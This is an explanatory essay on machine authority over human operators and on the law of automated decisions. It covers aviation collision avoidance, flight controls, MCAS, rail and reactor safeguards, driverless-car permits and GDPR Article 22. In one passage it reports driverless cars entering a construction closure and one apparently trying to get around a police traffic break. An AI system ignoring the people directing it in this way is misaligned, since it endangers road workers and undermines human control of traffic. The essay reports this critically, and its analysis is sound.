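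Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for both flights. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), only one controller was at work, covering two desks and two radio frequencies. The other had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on the radar screen without the controller's knowledge. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

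Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard the TCAS warning "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, ordered the Tupolev to descend. As its crew began to descend, with about 36 seconds left, TCAS instructed them to "climb, climb" and the Boeing's crew to "descend, descend".

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. He followed the instruction within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller then repeated the order to descend and warned of traffic to the right, although the Boeing was coming from the left.

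Thirteen seconds before impact, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio while another aircraft was calling on the other frequency, and the controller did not notice the crew's message. The two planes collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath it, and if the Tupolev had climbed, it would have passed above. The crews could therefore probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS.

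The BFU criticised the Tupolev crew's decision but found that the rules on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Russian airline's own manual treated TCAS as an addition to air traffic control, so the instructor's choice was understandable. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided after one crew also followed a controller's order to descend against a TCAS instruction to climb.

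### When TCAS prevails over the controller

In October 2002, long before it finished its report, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, require pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller had told them. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow TCAS instructions immediately, even against a controller's order, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller is also not responsible, during the manoeuvre, for keeping that aircraft apart from others the manoeuvre affects.

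TCAS takes precedence only briefly. ICAO guidance says that its instructions usually come between 15 and 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and until then the controller prevails. *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminded pilots of this after some ignored controllers or changed course merely because TCAS had shown them another aircraft.

The rule is a good one for several reasons. A controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution and explain it by radio, which may take longer than the crews have. TCAS has a very narrow task, because it only has to separate two aircraft vertically and needs no information about where they are going or why. It also has better data. The aviation magazine FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

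Coordination is probably the strongest reason for pilots to obey TCAS. In most systems, the risk of overriding the machine depends on whether the human is right. With TCAS, the other crew has already received the opposite instruction, so a pilot who disobeys may fly into an aircraft whose crew is obeying. More thought about the controller's order would not have helped the Tupolev's instructor, because nobody had told the crew what the Boeing was doing.

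Pilots may still refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft, such as one that would send it into a mountain. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* also keeps the pilot in command responsible for whatever action will "best avert collision". Such exceptions can weaken the rule to follow TCAS. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warned that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard TCAS when they could see the other aircraft. The aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the instruction.

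Pilots have never followed automated instructions in every case. The aviation journalist Learmount describes a Boeing 767 crew that ignored an automated instruction to descend and climbed as a controller had ordered, while an Airbus crew followed its own automated instruction to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Giving automated instructions precedence evidently does not remove pilots' habit of trusting a human controller.

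### Airbus and Boeing

A pilot still has to carry out a TCAS instruction, though on some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do it. Flight-envelope protection gives the machine more power by limiting what the pilot's controls can do, to keep the aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and forces at which it can fly safely.

On the Airbus A320, in service since 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load it with more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or let it stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777, which followed in 1995, also flies by computer, but its designers chose to make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches its limits, and a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them.

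Airbus's design guards mainly against a frightened or confused pilot, while Boeing's leaves room for an emergency that its engineers did not foresee. Defenders of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive with about twice the force an Airbus would allow, which bent the aircraft but saved everyone on board. A computer that capped the force might have prevented the recovery, but it might also have prevented the dive if it had limited the bank angle.

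Airbus's defenders can point to the A320 that landed on the Hudson River in New York in 2009 after both engines lost thrust from hitting birds. During the descent, the flight software let the captain pull the stick fully back without fear of a stall. But American investigators found that the same protection dampened the captain's last attempt to raise the nose before the aircraft hit the water.

Hard limits also depend on sensors. In 2008 the computers of a Qantas A330 acted on false data and twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people. The captain's stick at first had no effect. The following year, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers switched to a mode without stall protection, a pilot held the nose too high, and 228 people died. Bad data can thus cause the computers to override a pilot who is right or to switch off protection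 that a pilot needs. Serious accidents are now so rare on both makers' aircraft that the overall record does not show which approach is better.

### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved a different problem, because the pilots were supposed to prevail. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could act repeatedly.

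Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US regulator, the FAA. The company assumed that pilots would rarely encounter MCAS and, if it failed, would recognise the symptoms and follow an existing procedure for cutting power to the tail motor.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. The procedure could therefore work, but it depended on pilots diagnosing the failure of a system they had not heard of, amid several alarms.

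Boeing and the FAA then told airlines about the danger. When MCAS misfired on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, the crew did cut the power. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not adjust the tail by hand, and after they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Pilots needed to know about the software, but knowing about it did not give them a workable way to overrule it.

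Airbus pilots formally have less authority than the MAX pilots had, but they know the limits and train with them. Boeing's redesign strengthened the MAX pilots' ability to overrule MCAS in practice. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot move the tail further than the pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA also required new training before it allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

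### The captain's legal authority

ICAO's rules and US law both give the pilot in command "final authority" over an aircraft. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flying rules as far as necessary. This authority mainly settles disputes between people, such as when a pilot refuses to take off and the airline wants the flight to leave on time.

The principle that the captain has final authority is difficult to reconcile with hard limits on what pilots can command. It is compatible with the TCAS rule, which lets pilots refuse an unsafe instruction, but the normal protections on an Airbus contain no such exception, yet regulators certified the aircraft. In practice, the captain has final authority among the humans, but the designers decide in advance which orders the computers will carry out.

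Airlines and manufacturers have also considered reducing the number of pilots. Under one proposal, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. It raised problems such as the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the other pilot being drowsy after waking, and having no second person to catch errors.

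The Überlingen collision provides evidence for both sides of this dispute. The Boeing's captain was alone for the first seconds of the emergency and followed TCAS correctly. But the Zurich controller was also alone, and nobody else was there to notice that the two aircraft were at the same height. One person can carry out a clear instruction from a machine, but monitoring everything the machine does not cover is much harder to do alone.

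### Trains and reactors that stop themselves

Letting a machine overrule its operator is easier to justify on trains than on aircraft, because a train has fewer options and stopping is usually a safe one. The system therefore rarely has to choose between two dangerous actions.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. A month later Congress required railways to install positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. The system's onboard computer compares the train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead, and calculates the distance the train needs to stop. It warns the engineer first, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not slow down in time.

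Accident investigators had recommended automatic control of this kind since about 1970. Congress set a deadline of 2015, then extended it, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. Eight people died in Philadelphia in 2015 when an Amtrak train took a curve at more than twice the speed limit, on a stretch where the system was not yet working. The delay was mainly due to cost and technical difficulty, and hardly anyone argued that an engineer should be free to pass a red signal.

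American rules, as Crootof and colleagues describe them, also require designers to give a train's engineer adequate warning before the engineer has to act, and timely feedback about what the system is doing and why. Designers must guard against overreliance, keep a log of hazards and document their assumptions about human performance so that someone can check them later. MCAS would have failed several of these requirements. Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were among the main errors in MCAS's design.

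An older railway law suggests that automation alone may not make work safer. In 1893 Congress gave railways five years to fit automatic couplers, so that workers would not have to stand between wagons to join them. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, reports that one in 33 railway workers was injured in 1894, and one in 19 after the railways had complied. Jones blames lawmakers for ignoring how workers used the equipment. Heavier traffic or better reporting may explain part of the rise, but safety later improved after the introduction of accident reports, equipment standards and safety programmes.

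Nuclear reactors give the machine the strongest precedence over the operator in this group. When a reading such as temperature or pressure crosses a set limit, the protection system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. The standard that US regulators apply requires the protective sequence to finish once it has started, and an operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. Operators must also be able to start a shutdown themselves. Under British guidance, a plant should protect itself for roughly 30 minutes before it needs any human action, which gives people time to understand what has happened.

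This arrangement lets either the operator or the automatic system stop the reactor, but makes it hard for either to keep a dangerous one running. It would not work for TCAS, because an aircraft cannot simply stop in flight.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed why designers keep operators from interfering early. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and emergency cooling pumps later started automatically too. But water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. Operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the flow from the pumps. About half the core melted. Regulators responded partly by improving the information that operators receive. Crootof and colleagues note that applicants for certain reactor permits must now show a control room designed on "state-of-the-art human factor principles",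 and that the regulator's guidelines for these designs run to 563 pages.

Shutting down a machine can be unsafe. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had blocked some automatic shutdown signals during a test. When they pressed the shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power. Letting the automatic system overrule the operators would have helped only if it had shut the reactor down before it became so unstable.

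### Driverless cars by permission

Automatic braking is harder for a driverless car than for a train, because the car has to deal with children, roadworks and police officers, and stopping in a fast lane can be dangerous. Regulators have therefore authorised software to drive only on certain roads and in certain conditions.

In 2018, California gave Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, the state's first permit to test cars without a safety operator. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with limits of up to 65 miles per hour, by day and night. The state's motor vehicle department later announced permits for Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for autonomous services (California DMV, 2021). The companies also needed approval from the state's utilities commission to carry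 paying passengers.

These permits are a kind of boundary rule. The software drives within the approved area and conditions, and a human decides outside them. The state can also change these limits. In October 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road.

Newer California rules let emergency officials order a company's autonomous fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars violate such an order may face permit restrictions or suspension.

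On 11 November 2026 the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police hold back the vehicles behind them. Similar incursions into construction zones in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

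The California DMV's order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists. The company also paused freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

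*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo stressed that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported by Fortune in November 2026, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That is a serious argument against restricting the cars in general. But an average over all those miles reveals little about how a car behaves among road workers, and the department did not have to wait for a worker's death before acting.

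The traffic break is almost the reverse of Überlingen. TCAS had better information than the controller and could coordinate both aircraft, so it made sense for pilots to obey the machine. On the freeway, the officers knew why they were holding back traffic, and their method works only if every vehicle stays behind them. A car that follows its own plan is like the Tupolev crew, acting on one authority while everyone around it follows another.

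The department will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. A human driver who strayed into roadworks would normally get a fine and keep driving on the freeway, but a fault in Waymo's software is shared by thousands of cars.

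## Computers that judge people: from the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Speed is one of the better reasons for a pilot to obey a machine, because a pilot on a collision course has only seconds to act. It matters little when a computer judges a person, since a bank usually has days or weeks to decide on a loan, as does an office deciding whether to stop a pension. Legislators began to limit such judgments in the 1970s, when most government computers did little more than store and compare records.

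### Data banks and profiles

Governments had long kept files on people, but on paper and in separate offices. Computers made the files easy to combine. In 1965 a committee of American social scientists proposed a national data centre that would pool federal statistics, but the plan failed after hostile hearings in Congress. Germany's constitutional court approved a household survey in 1969 but warned that the state would violate human dignity if it registered and catalogued a person's whole personality.

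France's statistics office was computerising the number that identifies each citizen, in a project called SAFARI. Officials could have used the number to link files across government. *Le Monde* exposed the project in March 1974 under the headline "Safari, or the hunt for the French". The prime minister restricted such links within days and appointed a commission, whose work led to the law of 1978.

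Besides exposure, people worried that officials could decide a person's case from a joined-up file. Suppose a housing office receives a profile drawn from tax, police and credit records, and one entry shows a debt that the applicant has since repaid. The official can't tell that the entry is out of date, and the applicant may not know the profile exists. Since the profile looks complete, the official has little reason to ask the applicant about it.

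### Weizenbaum and the IBM slide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different objection. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with such programs.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some things even if they could, whereas many critics of artificial intelligence argued that computers would never be able to do certain things. He distinguished deciding (applying a procedure) from choosing (judging what matters). He thought people learn to choose by living a human life, with a body, a family and the knowledge that they will die. A computer might become highly intelligent, but its intelligence would be alien to human intelligence, so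 people should not give it "tasks that demand wisdom", such as the work of a judge or therapist.

He also argued that even the people in charge of large programs could no longer understand them, because many programmers had patched them over many years. Nobody could examine the rules such a program followed, so nobody took responsibility for the result.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Joseph Weizenbaum thought the question obscene. McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book and stood by the question. He qualified it by adding that we might only "eventually" be able to tell the computer, and that the knowledge should be something one person can reliably teach another.

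Weizenbaum's objection to incomprehensible programs would no longer apply if engineers could explain their systems. The strong form of his argument about wisdom would hold however well computers performed, but he gave no test for which decisions require wisdom. Checking whether someone's income is below a limit plainly doesn't. He was also not entirely consistent, because in one passage he based this argument on the fact that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, which implies that someone might learn how.

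People now quote a slide attributed to IBM far more often than the book. Its shorter argument is that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision". The evidence for the slide's origin is thin. In February 2017, a Twitter user posted a photograph of the page, which they had found among their father's work papers, and dated it to an internal IBM training course in 1979. The user later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivists could not find a copy when another enthusiast asked, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The software developer Simon Willison collected this history in 2025.

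The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for it is one person's account. Nothing shows that IBM ever adopted it as policy, so it does not count as a precedent. Its reasoning is also incomplete, since a company can hold a manager accountable for choosing to let a computer decide.

### The French law of January 1978

France's law on computing and freedoms of 6 January 1978 limited the use of automated profiling in decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Courts could not base such decisions on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality, while administrative bodies and private firms could not use it as the sole basis for theirs.

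Under the court rule, a French judge could not use a computer profile as a ground for a decision at all, whereas a French welfare office could use one as long as it also had some other ground. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court rule as a ban on rulings that rest "solely" on automated processing, but that describes the weaker rule. The Wisconsin judge who cited a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis would have had trouble complying with the court rule, even with several independent reasons for the sentence.

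Both rules covered only assessments of behaviour. A computer could still work out a pension from a date of birth and a contribution record, because that involves no judgment of what kind of person the pensioner is. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them. This was an early version of what lawyers now call a right to an explanation.

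The 1978 law created a regulator, the CNIL, which in 1981 objected to automatic selection by a health ministry system called GAMIN. The system processed the medical certificates that doctors filled in for every infant and selected families for priority visits from health and social workers. The CNIL objected even though the visits were meant to help the children. A person could still have assessed the family during the visit, but only after the computer had labelled it a risk.

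France has since loosened the rule for administrative decisions. A 2018 law let authorities decide individual cases entirely by algorithm if they tell the person, can explain the result and do not use sensitive data such as health records. The Constitutional Council upheld this but added that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation, because officials must be able to explain in detail how the program reached its result. The ban still applies to courts, with updated wording, after nearly half a century. It may have lasted partly because French courts had no profiling software to give up, whereas tax and benefits offices had millions of files to process.

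### The American path: check the match

The United States had similar data banks and regulated the records in them. In 1973 an advisory committee to the federal health and welfare department, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed that no record system should be secret, that people should be able to see and correct their records, and that nobody should use a record for a new purpose without consent. Congress included much of this in the Privacy Act of 1974. Neither the report's principles nor the Act required that a person make any particular decision.

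Computer matching, which compares two lists to find people who appear on both, caused trouble. In 1977 the health and welfare department began comparing welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find employees improperly claiming benefits. A match is only a lead, because two people can share a name, a clerk can mistype a number, and money in someone's account may not be theirs to spend. After Massachusetts compared its welfare rolls with bank records in 1982, it moved to cut off benefits to an elderly nursing-home resident whose savings included money set aside for a funeral, as the rules allowed.

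The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 therefore put several steps between a match and a cut. A federal agency that matches records to check benefits, or a state agency that uses the result, may not stop, reduce or finally deny a payment until it has done the following:

1. It must independently verify the information. If the match concerns income or assets, this means confirming the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and when.
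2. It must send the person a notice of what it found and how to contest it.
3. It must wait until the period for contesting the findings has ended, which is 30 days if the benefit programme does not set its own.

In the nursing-home case, the computer had the right account and balance, but the conclusion was still wrong. This shows why Congress asked about access to the money as well as the amount.

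The law resembles an approval rule, since the machine's output has no effect until the agency confirms it, but it does not explicitly require a human to do the confirming. In 1990 Congress let agencies skip independent verification for some narrow kinds of data if an internal board was highly confident of their accuracy. That exception makes sense in a law meant to prevent mistakes, though it would hardly fit in a rule based on dignity. The Act depends on having a fact to check, which limits what it can do about profiles. An investigator can find out who owns a bank account, but no document would confirm that someone has an unreliable personality.

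### Why Europe and the United States diverged

*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces the difference between European and American law to their views of automation. European law treated a fully automated judgment as a threat to the dignity of the person judged, so it provided a right to human involvement. American law tended to promote full automation because it treated computers as fair and objective. In this account, the disagreement began long before machine learning.

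American credit law fits this account well. In the 1970s Congress banned discrimination in lending, and regulators had to decide when a lender could consider an applicant's age. Their rules let a statistically sound scoring system use age, as long as being 62 or older did not count against an applicant. A loan officer who relied on personal judgment had much less freedom to consider it. The regulators thus trusted scoring formulas more than loan officers, and they had some reason to, because loan officers had a long record of refusing women and black applicants on instinct.

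The contrast is only partial, because in 1970 the US Supreme Court had already required a hearing before an impartial decision-maker when a state wanted to end someone's welfare payments. Americans could therefore get a human hearing under the ordinary law of fair procedure, at least in disputes with the government, and had less need for a special rule about computers. In 2020 Huq thought American law was moving towards a right to a human decision, especially in criminal justice, and cited the *Loomis* limits as an example.

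Europe's right to human involvement had its own risks. It was one of five case studies Jones used in 2015 to argue that lawmakers often try to protect a value by simply adding a human to an automated process or removing one, and that this can leave the value less protected than before. If the law requires only that a person be present, a firm can comply by including a person who adds nothing.

### From the 1995 directive to Article 22

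The European Commission had seen part of this problem while drafting a common data protection law. It warned in 1992 that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Yet the text that followed did little to address this risk.

Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied only when the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person. The directive dropped the separate, stricter French rule for courts and spread the weaker one across Europe. The right was hard to enforce. Each country wrote it into law differently,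 and for two decades hardly anyone relied on it in court.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied directly in every member state since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 22 applies only to decisions that meet two conditions.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling. As Rijo notes, European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful and "not a token review". The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Choosing which advertisement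 someone sees normally has neither kind of effect.

If both conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it falls under one of three exceptions:

| Exception | Example | Protection for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract | A lender that must answer more online applications than its staff could read | Human intervention, a chance to state a view, and a way to contest the decision |
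| EU or national law authorises it | A tax office that issues assessments by computer | Suitable safeguards, which the authorising law must contain |
| The person gives explicit consent | An applicant who agrees to an instant automated answer | The same as for contracts |

An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

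The weak point of Article 22 of the GDPR is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that adds a human reviewer escapes the whole article, including people's rights to contest the decision and state their view. Stricter safeguards therefore give companies more reason to hire someone just to click "confirm". Regulators responded by examining what the reviewer does, which requires them to investigate the company's internal practices.

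### Scores and explanations in the EU's court

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision in itself because banks nearly always followed it. A score counts as a decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person. The credit agency then needs one of the GDPR's three exceptions for automated decisions to produce the score, even if bank employees are involved in the lending decision.

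The court did not specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply, so the answer can depend on refusal rates that the bank holds and the applicant has never seen. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers had told it the score was important but not usually decisive on its own, though those customers had an interest in saying so.

Someone who wants to contest a score also has to know how it was produced. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court let SCHUFA keep its formula as a trade secret. The CJEU gave trade secrets less protection in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk.

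The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that an ordinary person could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. A suitable explanation might show how much the result would have changed if particular data had been different. For example, an agency could tell an applicant that the same income with two more years at the same address would have led to approval. Unlike a page of coefficients, this gives the applicant something to check or dispute.

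A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the two interests. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply, according to Rijo. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

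These rulings make the right to review more useful, but they also show how much work it leaves to the person affected. The phone customer went to the data protection authority and then through the courts over a contract that cost less than a cinema ticket each month. Few people would do the same. PPC Land also cites a survey by the Dutch regulator, published in April 2026, in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

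### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came from the same Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically blocked drivers' accounts in Europe. The blocks were temporary for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanent if ratings stayed low. The regulator found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

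The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at Uber's decisions about drivers first. The regulator did not object to Uber rating or removing drivers. Even a temporary block was significant enough for Article 22, because a blocked driver could not take rides or earn money through the platform. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process.

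Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also called the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected. By Uber's count, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

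That number makes €825 million look enormous, but it also means about one deactivation every three days across a continent, so a single employee could have examined each one carefully. The suspensions for suspected fraud are a harder case, because a company has a fair reason to stop a fraud before someone reads the file. The software looked for drivers who took needless detours or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. There is no public count of those suspensions, but if they were numerous, having a person review each one beforehand would have cost much more.

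An earlier case shows how much depends on what a human reviewer does. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam over dismissals for alleged fraud, and Uber responded that its staff had examined the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the appeal court examined the same process and found that human involvement in several of the dismissals was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or that they had spoken to the drivers.

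The 2026 fine is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests. It was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half the maximum, and Uber has appealed. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge. The decision also came six years after the French human rights league complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and by then Uber had stopped the practice. A driver who lost an income in 2019 gets nothing from the fine, but a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a separate class action for compensation.

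### Britain loosens the rule and the EU considers it

Uber's blocking of drivers might be lawful in Britain today. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation no longer has to rely on one of the three exceptions before a computer makes a significant decision about someone. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must tell the person about the decision and give them a right to have it reviewed.

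The old structure still applies to sensitive data. A lender that uses health records to refuse a loan automatically needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which lets them change the scope of the rules without a new Act.

On the facts the Dutch regulator found, the new British rules would let Uber block a driver at once, and the driver could ask for a human review afterwards. Uber could still be in breach for failing to explain its decisions, but not for leaving a person out at the start. A prompt review may be nearly as good as a prior check for a borrower who can apply elsewhere the next day, but it is a much poorer substitute for someone who needs this week's earnings to pay the rent.

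In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but a company relying on the contract exception could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

That would greatly weaken the "necessary" requirement. Regulators have read it strictly, so a firm with a workable human alternative has trouble showing that it needs the computer to decide alone. Under the Commission's text, Uber could have argued that it had to enforce its contracts with drivers and that the availability of 126 human reviews was irrelevant. It would still have had to give the drivers a review afterwards.

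The member states' governments did not like the idea. The first compromise draft in the Council, where they negotiate, was dated 20 February 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's main changes to the GDPR, on pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training, and mentions none to Article 22.

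The Commission's version could still return in the final negotiations, which cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the negotiators agree on a text.

### A human decision or a good one?

If Huq is right that people are owed a well-calibrated machine decision, all these rules protect the wrong thing. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a standard that courts could enforce and that also covers fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment.

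Part of the argument is that no decision is made purely by a machine. People choose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold for refusal, so a right to a human decision is a claim about when a human takes part. Someone who demands a person at the end has to explain why that moment matters more than the design stage, where a single choice affects every applicant. If a lender sets its threshold badly, having people review the decisions afterwards will do less good than having a competent statistician involved at the design stage.

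Human judgment can also be plainly worse. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which had been using a very effective program to predict which homes had dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose the homes in 2018 and found bad pipes at a far lower rate. As a result, more families presumably drank contaminated water for longer.

The example is strong evidence about accuracy but doesn't address dignity, because the program was judging pipes, and the French law of 1978 would not have applied to it. Defenders of the European approach object to a machine assessing what sort of person someone is and then acting on the answer without anyone having listened to that person. Using even a perfectly calibrated score means treating an applicant as one of a group of similar people. Among a hundred applicants with a 20 per cent risk of default, about eighty would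 have repaid, and each may have something to say that the score leaves out.

Huq retells a case that supports this reply. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman applying for federal housing assistance, and the mistake was found only when a conscientious employee checked. Better software might have prevented it, but even good software makes some mistakes. To prove that a whole system is badly calibrated, Taylor would have needed data on thousands of other applicants, while the employee needed only her file to find the mistake in her case.

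However, the dignity argument does not fit Article 22 well. If an automated judgment treats a person as an object, it is odd that the article allows one when a phone contract requires it. The French rule for courts has no exceptions and fits the argument much better. Human officials can also treat people as objects, and an applicant may feel no more respected by a clerk with a checklist than by a computer with a score.

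The two camps disagree less than they seem to about the most serious decisions. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgment, and out of those where nothing measurable tracks the quality to be predicted, such as good performance in some jobs. Weizenbaum would have agreed about the first kind. Most of their dispute is therefore over cases like the Uber drivers with low ratings. A program can predict quite well whether a driver's next passenger will be dissatisfied, but it is much harder to judge whether the driver deserves to lose the work, since passengers also give low ratings because of traffic, an accent or a fare they thought too high.

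## Automated trading: halts and limits after the crash of 1987

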